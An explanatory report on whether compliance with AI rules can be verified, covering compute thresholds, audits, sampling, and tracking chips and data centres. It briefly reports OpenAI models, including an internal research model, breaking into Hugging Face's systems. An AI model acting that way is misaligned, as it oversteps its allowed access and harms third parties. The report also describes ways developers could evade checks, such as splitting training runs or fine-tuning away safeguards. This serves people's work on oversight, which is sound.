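# Can compliance with AI rules be verified? Frontier models compared with downstream applications

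## What it means to verify compliance with a rule

Verification is how one party establishes whether another is following a rule that binds it. Tax authorities, bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors do it. It has become a practical matter for artificial intelligence because governments have started to make rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that the European Union, the United States and China have laws or initiatives under which public bodies oversee AI developers and developers report on what their systems can do. It adds that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

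Some of these rules concern frontier models, the few general-purpose models that are the most capable of their time and take enormous computing facilities to create. Others concern downstream applications, the products, services and devices that firms build on AI models, such as hiring tools, medical chatbots and drones. These applications are very numerous and run almost anywhere, so a check that works on a frontier developer may be useless on them.

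### How developers make and run a model

A current AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. The finished weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy. Fine-tuning is further, much cheaper training that changes how a finished model behaves. For example, it can make the model decline dangerous requests or stop declining them. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a user's question, and it doesn't change the weights.

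Compute means both the chips that do this work and the calculations they perform. The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A data centre houses the chips with their power and cooling, and a cluster is a set of chips that work together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls compute use "large-scale" when it would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. It puts the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Five thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of that speed for ninety days would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

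Creating a frontier model takes far more resources than modifying an existing one, and this difference matters a great deal for verifying compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that the largest models of 2025 took tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create. Someone can modify an openly released model and run it on a small scale with consumer hardware for thousands of dollars.

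### Verification and its neighbours

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that operates it. Suppose a law requires developers to test each model for help with biological weapons before release. Running the test and scoring the answers is evaluation, while verification is establishing that the developer ran the test on the model it later released and reported the true score. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier with a perfect set of tests might have no confidential way to run them, or might not know that another model exists.

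In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records and technology to give others assurance about them. An audit usually includes both verification and evaluation. Monitoring is the repeated or continuous collection of information, such as power readings or usage logs. It provides evidence for verification but does not by itself establish whether anyone broke a rule. The distinction between monitoring and verification is not strict. Harack and colleagues define verification broadly enough to include "reporting" and "monitoring", though they use the word mainly for the more robust methods.

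Enforcement comes after verification, when somebody has to penalise or stop the violator. In nuclear control, different bodies do the two jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear programmes are not used for weapons, reports apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council, and the states decide what to do. Some proposals for AI hardware would combine the two jobs in a chip that checks compliance and enforces the rule by being physically unable to run an unapproved program.

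Harack and colleagues list three purposes of verification: detecting violations, deterring them through the prospect of detection, and letting a party that complies show that it does. The third explains why a firm or a state might want others to check it. Verification cannot make up for a badly designed rule. Even if an inspector establishes beyond doubt that a developer used fewer than a given number of FLOP, the model may still be dangerous.

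### Correctness and completeness

Writers on AI verification borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that must show it complies, and the verifier is the party that checks. Most schemes begin with a declaration, in which the prover states what it has or does, such as how many chips it owns and what it ran on them. Declarations are useful even though a cheating prover will lie in them, because they give the verifier a list of specific claims to test instead of an open-ended search.

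The verifier then has to check whether the prover's declaration is correct, meaning that what it states is true, and complete, meaning that it includes everything it should. A declaration is incorrect if it reports a training run as half its real size, and incomplete if it leaves out the run or the whole data centre where it took place. Baker and colleagues adapt these two tests from the IAEA's practice. They also point out that an honest declaration can describe a breach. A developer might openly list training data that contains prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody notices, so the verifier still has to check the declared facts against the rule.

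Completeness is harder to verify. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can show it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as the established way to prove possession of a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. No single act, however, can demonstrate an absence. Inspectors could see every room of a declared data centre and still learn nothing about a building in another province. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) traces the agency's present emphasis on completeness to the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in states where inspections had focused mainly on declared facilities.

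A verifier who cannot prove that nothing is hidden can still limit how much could be, if the activity needs an input that exists in a known, finite quantity. Suppose a country has a million advanced AI chips and inspectors tie 950,000 of them to permitted work. Any hidden work then runs on at most 50,000 chips. Secret chip production would make that figure too low, but there is some limit to the error, because money and engineers used in a secret factory are unavailable to the open ones. The argument mostly fails for downstream applications. Copying a file of weights removes nothing from anyone's inventory, and the copy may run on an ordinary computer that no register lists.

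Some rules need only part of this work. To check a cap on how many chips a company may own, the verifier looks for undeclared clusters and can ignore what the declared ones compute. For a rule that a company must run the model it advertises, and not a cheaper one, the verifier needs to check only correctness. A ban on some kind of training is the hardest of these to verify, because a single hidden run breaks it. Baker and colleagues add that when a rule needs several checks, the weakest largely determines how strong the whole scheme is. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, a company intent on cheating would build a hidden data centre, so the scheme's real detection rate is about 20 per cent.

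### Who is checking whom

How hard it is to verify compliance depends on what the verifier can demand and how far the prover would go to deceive it. A regulator checking a firm under its own law has the easiest task, because it can usually compel the firm to hand over records and admit inspectors, and can punish refusal. It more often lacks competence than access. Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors partly so that oversight does not depend entirely on governments' technical expertise, capacity and speed.

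A customer checking a supplier, or an auditor the supplier has let in, sees only what the contract allows. Frontier developers today typically arrange outside access to non-public information through bespoke contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence such a check justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor can rule out significant deception only at the highest, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. They place the best current practice at level 1, so an AI audit today can find errors and carelessness but cannot rule out deliberate deception. Its findings also go out of date, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. An audit of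 a company that builds applications on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model.

No court can compel a state to let a rival in to check its compliance, and the state being checked may have the resources of a major intelligence service. Harack and colleagues assume that states will try to demonstrate compliance while also looking for ways to cheat, which makes even the measuring equipment suspect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that before rivals could rely on checks through computing hardware, they would need components that detect tampering, joint audits for hidden "backdoors", and supply chains secure enough to stop anyone from altering or diverting chips on the way. If a state refuses to be checked, the refusal is still informative, and an agreement can treat it as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

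A method that works among firms may therefore fail among states. One example in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) is confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets an agreed program run on private data and release only the result. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not count on it to protect state secrets from a great power that tried hard to break it. But a mechanism that satisfies two rival militaries would probably also satisfy a company worried about trade secrets.

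### The transparency-security tradeoff

The information that proves compliance may also expose secrets or weaknesses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman studied this transparency-security tradeoff in arms control. Inspectors counting warheads at a military base also see how the base is defended. Harack and colleagues recount that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because foreign powers might have used what they learned about his regime's security apparatus to attack it.

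The tradeoff is more severe when the information is sensitive or a check exposes a lot of irrelevant detail, and less severe when the other side's spies already know the details. AI involves sensitive information. Model weights and training methods are the core property of the firms that own them, and a copied weights file works as well as the original. A list of data centres is less sensitive, though an army that depends on their chips will not want an adversary to know where they all are.

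Verification therefore depends heavily on how little a check can reveal and still work. A "pass" or "fail" reveals almost nothing, but a few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm or some training data. Cryptographic commitments, short strings that bind the prover to particular data without revealing it, are one tool for limiting what a check reveals. Harack points out that the verifier has secrets too. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a prover who sees the questions beforehand can prepare a model to pass them while defeating their purpose.

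### What a sample can catch

No verifier can examine everything, and the IAEA states outright that absolute assurance is impossible. Inspectors sample instead. Suppose that a share f of a prover's records breaks the rule, where a record might be a logged user request, a training file or a job run in a data centre. One record drawn at random is innocent with probability 1 − f. If the verifier draws n records from a large pool, all of them are innocent with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of drawing at least one bad record is

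1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of records are bad, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. That chance is nearly the same whether the pool holds a hundred thousand records or ten million. If only one record in a million is bad, the chance falls to about 0.03 per cent, and the verifier would have to draw about three million records to raise it to 95 per cent.

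The IAEA plans its inspections with a close variant of this formula, n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where n is the number of items to sample, N is the number of items in a store, β is the highest chance of missing a violation that inspectors will accept, and D is the number of items a cheat would have to tamper with to divert a given amount of material. For a 90 per cent chance of detection in a store of 1,000 containers, inspectors need to sample 206 if the cheat would have to tamper with ten containers, but 900 if the cheat would have to tamper with only one.

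These figures overstate the chance of detection because they assume that the verifier recognises every bad record it draws. The IAEA separates the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it, and detection requires both steps. If the verifier recognises only half of the bad records it draws, the 95 per cent in the first example falls to 78, and if it recognises one in ten, to 26. An AI developer that disguises forbidden work as routine work is trying to lower the probability of identification. The verifier must also choose the sample itself, unpredictably and from a complete pool. If the prover has kept the bad records out of the pool, f is zero and no sample is large enough to find them, which is the completeness problem again.

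Sampling therefore suits violations that occur in large numbers. Harack and colleagues consider a developer that evades a rule on large training runs by splitting one run into a thousand small jobs. If the developer runs 100,000 jobs in total, f is 1 per cent, and 300 random checks will probably find at least one of the thousand, provided that the checks can tell such a job from a legitimate one.

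Sampling is unlikely to catch a single catastrophic use, such as one request for help with a pathogen among millions of harmless requests, unless the sample is impractically large. A larger sample also produces more false alarms. If three million records contained about three real cases, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent records would raise about 30,000 false alarms. For such dangers, it is better to check something that applies to every request, such as whether the developer's filter was running on all traffic, although this doesn't show whether the filter works. Baker and colleagues describe a similar limit to their own methods, which can verify a rule about 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data but may not be able to verify a rule about all of it, since a small amount of compute is enough to break that rule.

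## Where the line between frontier and downstream falls, and why it should matter for checking

Lawmakers who want stricter rules for frontier models than for the applications built on them need a test that separates the two, and most have chosen training compute. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) describes the European Union's main AI law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for capability because it is much easier to measure.

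### The thresholds

The AI Act's rules for models bind the "provider", the firm or other body that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP also poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. A provider can contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof and cannot cite its own safety measures. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those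 of models above it.

The Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. One multiplies the number of chips N, the time they ran L, their peak speed H and the average share of that speed they achieved U:

C = N × L × H × U

The other works for many large language models. It uses the number of weights P and the number of tokens D, the word fragments that make up the training text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

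The cluster of 5,000 H100s in the earlier example would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 29 days. Because the formulas use different records, an inspector who had both the chip logs and the model's size and training data could check one estimate against the other. The result would still be approximate, and the Commission asks only that estimates be accurate to within 30 per cent, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25. The regulator gets more help from the timing rule, which requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the line. Since firms allocate compute in advance, this may be before training starts.

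California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a threshold ten times higher. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, considering among other things whether outsiders could verify who falls under them. Revenue is easier to verify than compute because auditors and tax authorities already check company accounts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of companies to cover among California's design decisions and reports that the law has inspired similar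 frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Proposals widen the range of thresholds further. Rahman (2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*) cites a proposal for an international ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold.

Downstream firms often modify a model before they use it. Under the European Commission's test, such a firm becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original, which the Commission's *General FAQ* describes as an exceptional case. A firm that cannot know or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, a firm that knows this can use up to 10^26 FLOP on changes without becoming a provider, while a firm that has no way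 to find out must stop at a thirtieth of that. To apply the rule, a regulator has to establish what the firm could have known as well as how much compute it used.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a small firm takes a very capable open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tunes it to stop declining dangerous requests. Eight H100s running for a week, at the speed assumed earlier, perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of even the lower limit for modifiers, so the firm does not become a model provider in the EU. It also seems to fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, which is someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute. The firm is legally downstream even though it has removed the model's safeguards and left its capabilities intact.

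Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities. The Commission does not include the large model's training compute in the small model's total. By the second formula, training a model with 8 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold, no matter how capable the model that produced the tokens is.

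The compute used to generate those tokens does count if the developer keeps the text private, as does the compute for text it generated and discarded. Generation takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token. Ten trillion tokens from a model with 200 billion weights would add 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total would stay under the threshold. But if the developer kept only one token in ten, generation would have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP, putting the small model well over the threshold. Publishing the text would apparently bring it back under, because the Commission excludes compute for publicly accessible synthetic data. An inspector could not determine any of this from the finished weights. It is also unclear what happens when a firm distils its own model, since the Commission treats whatever a provider develops from one large training run as the same model.

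An agent is software that lets a model carry out a task over many steps, for instance by browsing the web and running code. A firm that builds an agent on a hosted model trains nothing and never holds the weights. The firm is therefore downstream on any compute test, even if its product can do nearly everything the frontier model can. The EU regulates the product as an AI system, and the strictest rules apply if its intended purpose is "high-risk", as in hiring or education. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarises the Commission's draft guidance, under which a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. A sentence in the sales material can therefore change a program's legal category even if the code stays the same. If the frontier developer sells the agent itself, it has to follow the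 rules for both models and systems.

A developer may also keep its best model to itself, in which case no customer can report problems with it and no outsider can test it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that, by OpenAI's account, a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš argues that the AI Act may cover such models. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the Commission treats a model as being on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Whether helping to write the next model's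 training code is such a process is open to dispute.

California's rule is clearer here. A firm becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run, even if it never releases the model. If its revenue is above the limit, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The public gets a report on a model only when the developer makes that model available to others.

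### Is it still a small number?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and that count is a minimum. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. When the Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025, Epoch AI had already counted at least 201 models above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and possibly another 126, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

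The first model Epoch AI lists above 10^26 FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. For models above 10^25 FLOP, it forecasts 103 to 306, with a median of 165. The two forecasts for 10^26 FLOP are compatible, since Epoch AI's figure would be a little over 100 at the end of 2028 if it grew from 30 to 200 at a constant percentage rate. Both depend on recent growth continuing, and Epoch AI's projection includes only models it considers notable, so it probably misses some that are well behind the frontier.

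These figures count models. There are fewer developers, because one developer often makes several models, but checking them all is still a large workload. The EU's evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each model on Epoch AI's list, or one for every four or five models at the end of 2028 if the unit does not grow.

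Applications are much harder to count than frontier models, of which there are some dozens, soon to be hundreds. A firm that builds a hiring tool on a hosted model buys no cluster, trains nothing and may not tell its customers which model it uses. One model can support any number of products, each in use at any number of firms. No complete register of these products exists, and nobody can state their number with confidence. The EU will have a partial register. According to Mayer Brown, providers that consider a system exempt from the high-risk rules must enter it in a database, though the rules for high-risk uses will not apply until 2 December 2027. Such a database contains only what providers choose to declare, so the completeness problem arises again.

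Whether the number of frontier models stays small depends mostly on how legislators set and revise the threshold. A fixed FLOP threshold will cover more models every year. A threshold that rises with the frontier could keep the list short, and the Commission already interprets the Act's phrase "high-impact capabilities" as relative to the most advanced models of the time. But a model does not become less dangerous when a better one appears. One that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 still can in 2029, when it may be far below a revised threshold. California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among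 the Commission's plans for the year. Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to changing it, despite requests from experts and EU governments.

### The claimed asymmetry

People who expect frontier rules to be easier to verify usually argue that frontier developers are few, that they need hardware that is scarce and hard to hide, and that the rules for them can be stated as facts about a computation, such as how many FLOP a training run used. They say that many firms make applications, which run on ordinary computers and which anyone can copy or update overnight, and that whether an application complies depends on who uses it and for what.

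The number of frontier developers should stay manageable for some years if the threshold moves. The claim about hardware is sound for training a model. Rahman considers frontier-scale data centres impossible to hide because of their size and power use, though a determined developer might split a training run across many small sites. Hardware is less useful for telling frontier from downstream, because many applications use the same data centres. When an agent sends a request to a hosted frontier model, the model runs on AI chips much like those used to train it. A verifier at the data centre could in principle check which model answered and whether the developer's filters were on, but could not see what the customer then did with the answer.

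The claim that frontier rules concern facts about a computation is the weakest of the three, at least for the laws now in force. It fits a cap on training compute or a ban on certain training data. But the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks and to maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published plans. Verifying compliance with these duties requires judging an organisation's conduct. Some rules for applications are simpler. Since August 2026, providers of new chatbots in the EU have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone can check a given chatbot by opening it, although finding all the chatbots is harder.

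Software that customers install on their own machines is easier to copy than a hosted model. The two differ less in how often they are updated, because frontier developers also change their models often.

The best argument for the asymmetry seems to be that compliance can depend on context. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as Mayer Brown reports it, a hiring tool that writes a job description from qualifications a human has chosen may be exempt from the high-risk rules, while one that generates the required qualifications is high-risk. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision, but an inspector with a full copy of the software could not tell how much weight a recruiter gives to the scores. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a model finds a vulnerability in some software. The request and the answer may be identical whether the user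 is an authorized security tester or a criminal, so a log of the exchange would not reveal a violation.

### Development, deployment and devices

Harack and colleagues make a related argument, but they compare development with deployment, and give four reasons why deployment is generally harder to regulate. People use models for many purposes, in many places and on many kinds of equipment, and rules can hardly account for them all. Checking use probably requires much more private or security-sensitive information than checking development. Even a small amount of use might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, so a verifier would have to examine a large proportion of all use. Finally, most existing techniques for confirming that a particular model produced a particular output are many times slower than producing the output.

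The variety of contexts and the need for private information both increase further downstream, where the verifier has to look into clinics and personnel departments. Dangerous rare uses and slow checks are just as much a problem for a frontier developer that serves its own model to millions of people. Better engineering could speed up the checks. Harack and colleagues also suggest reducing the work by checking a random subset of outputs, which the verifier would choose after the prover had committed to its records. This could catch a developer that routinely ran an unapproved model, but it would probably miss an isolated request for help with a weapon.

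The same authors estimated whether states could verify different kinds of international agreement, both with the means available in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Kind of agreement | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
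| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources | Work towards a shared international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

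The "political limitations" are that the state sending knowledge or chips must be willing to accept the risk of misuse. All the entries are expert judgements, and the report's authors do not all endorse every claim in it. But the assumptions behind the entries are deliberately pessimistic. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can train large models across scattered small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may soon get far more capability from the same compute. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover even that. A "yes" for 2030 under these conditions is fairly encouraging, but it depends on five years of work, including designing and installing special verification hardware.

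The "yes" for data centres covers both training and running models there. The table's results on regulation therefore depend on where a computation takes place and how secret it is, which is not the same as whether it is frontier or downstream. A frontier developer's own chatbot is deployment in a data centre. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home is doing development outside one. A hiring tool that uses a hosted model is a downstream application, and all its requests pass through a data centre. If its maker switches to an open-weight model on an office computer, the requests no longer pass through a data centre.

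Ordinary civilian applications are largely missing from this analysis. For mobile devices, Harack and colleagues concentrate on sensitive ones such as weapons, where states have strong reasons to refuse inspection. Their assessment of weapons is a poor guide to the prospects for verifying medical chatbots or hiring tools. A hospital or an employer cannot usually turn away its own regulator on grounds of national security, so the secrecy problem is much milder. The regulator's difficulty is the number of hospitals and employers, which research on verifying treaties between states has had little reason to study.

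## Finding the chips and data centres

Verifying completeness for a limit on frontier training means making sure no data centre or large stock of chips is missing from the inspectors' list. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the policing of an agreement on AI hardware into three jobs. "Preventing escape" means keeping supervised facilities from breaking the rules, "preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition" means making sure new chips go only to those facilities, and "detecting hidden capacity" means finding existing chips elsewhere.

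Researchers sorted the measures in eight published proposals by purpose. Their tables list fifteen kinds of measure for preventing escape, eleven for controlling new chips and only eight for finding hidden ones. Yet they expect detection of hidden capacity to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Inspectors can supervise chips one by one, and a factory can record every chip it ships, whether a violation takes a hundred thousand chips or a hundred. But fewer chips fit in a smaller building, which is harder to find.

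### From the factory to the data centre

A frontier AI chip combines a logic chip, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly. Very few companies can make these parts. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins logic to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. An agency that wanted to count every new chip could therefore post inspectors at a few dozen factories, which is much less work than visiting every buyer.

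In the scheme Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the agency would record each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm its installation in a supervised facility. It would refuse other transfers by default and halt production at any factory it could not track. Inspectors could also check a factory's count against its inputs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip supplies already compares the chips each designer appears to have made with the available wafers, packaging and memory, and inspectors could do the same with better data. If a packaging plant received memory for 100,000 chips and declared 80,000, it would have to account for the rest.

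Production may not stay concentrated in so few firms for much longer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that this concentration is ending while the tools that depend on it still need years of development. China is already building a separate supply chain, whose weak point is memory. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. That would still be far more chips than one large training run needs, so inspectors would have to cover Chinese factories too. However, Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

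A registry lists where a chip should be, but somebody may have moved it. One proposed check estimates a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a server. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and timings from several servers narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check fails if somebody extracts the key, and many of the chips already in use cannot perform it.

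Nobody has run a registry like this. The closest thing to a test is the United States' ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. (One H100-equivalent is enough hardware to match the peak speed of one Nvidia H100.) The 90 per cent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000, and Epoch AI assumed that the detected share was between 10 and 80 per cent. A second estimate, based on the number of Chinese dealers and the volumes they handle, gave a range that largely overlaps with the first.

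This evidence comes from export controls without chip-by-chip tracking, and some cases suggest tracking would have helped. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. A registry would make that comparison routine. Customs records can reveal similar gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. But a gap in the records only suggests that chips are missing, and someone would still have to find them.

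### Searching from outside

Even a perfect registry would start after millions of chips were already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

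The true ceiling could be higher because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them or where they are, and its total for China excludes smuggled chips. The chips that appear to be missing from Megaspeed's sites had a known owner, so a hidden cluster could include chips that the ownership figures count as traced.

Fewer chips have a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 15 per cent from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database put coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79. A research organisation had roughly tripled its coverage in a year using mostly public documents and commercial satellite images,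 so the 15 per cent reflected how much work Epoch AI had done by then more than any limit on what can be found. States with intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media posts, and then studies it using satellite images, permits and company documents. It looks in the images for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It uses the number and size of the cooling units to estimate the site's power and then its chips. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched a permit. The owner doesn't have to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, company disclosures and what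 is known about Huawei's chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities only down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The table gives their descriptions of facilities of this size and smaller. The last column shows how long each would take to perform 10^25 FLOP, under assumptions explained later.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | What has a similar power use | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
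|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, large hospital and university campuses | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Hotels, large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of mid-sized commercial customers | 8 years |

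The 10 MW limit is based only on Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres, which identified every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. As Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, this shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but smaller sites may also be detectable with more effort. The limit could instead be too optimistic, because recognising a data centre in a given image is easier than searching a whole country for one. Epoch AI notes that standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. It also warns that its database may miss many sites below 100 MW. None of this accounts for deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

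Electricity records are another way to find data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, but many other customers do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some far larger than 10 MW. Ansari found no published study of how often a search of power data would mistake something else for AI training. The records also come from utilities, which a hostile government controls, and do not cover sites that generate their own power.

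In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest that banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware, much as they now report signs of money laundering. This again works best for large sites. At Rahman's assumed price of $25,000 per H100, 10,000 chips cost $250 million, which is hard to spend unnoticed in a market economy. A hundred chips cost $2.5 million, an unremarkable purchase for a medium-sized company. Baker and colleagues would also examine the records of firms that supply data centres, since these buildings need many specialised components besides chips.

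Informants can reveal a site even when nothing is visible from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, including spies, leaks and interviews, as feasible within a year. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and awards in a 2016 case against Merrill Lynch totalled $83 million. The US Senate has passed a bill that would apply this model to violations of the chip export controls. Such rewards are less useful against a government that can watch its engineers and punish their families, and a small site employs few people who could talk.

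An inspection can confirm what a photograph or a tip only suggests, but inspectors need to know where to go and have the right to enter at short notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that intelligence agencies and police forces combine all these sources and use inspections to follow up what they find.

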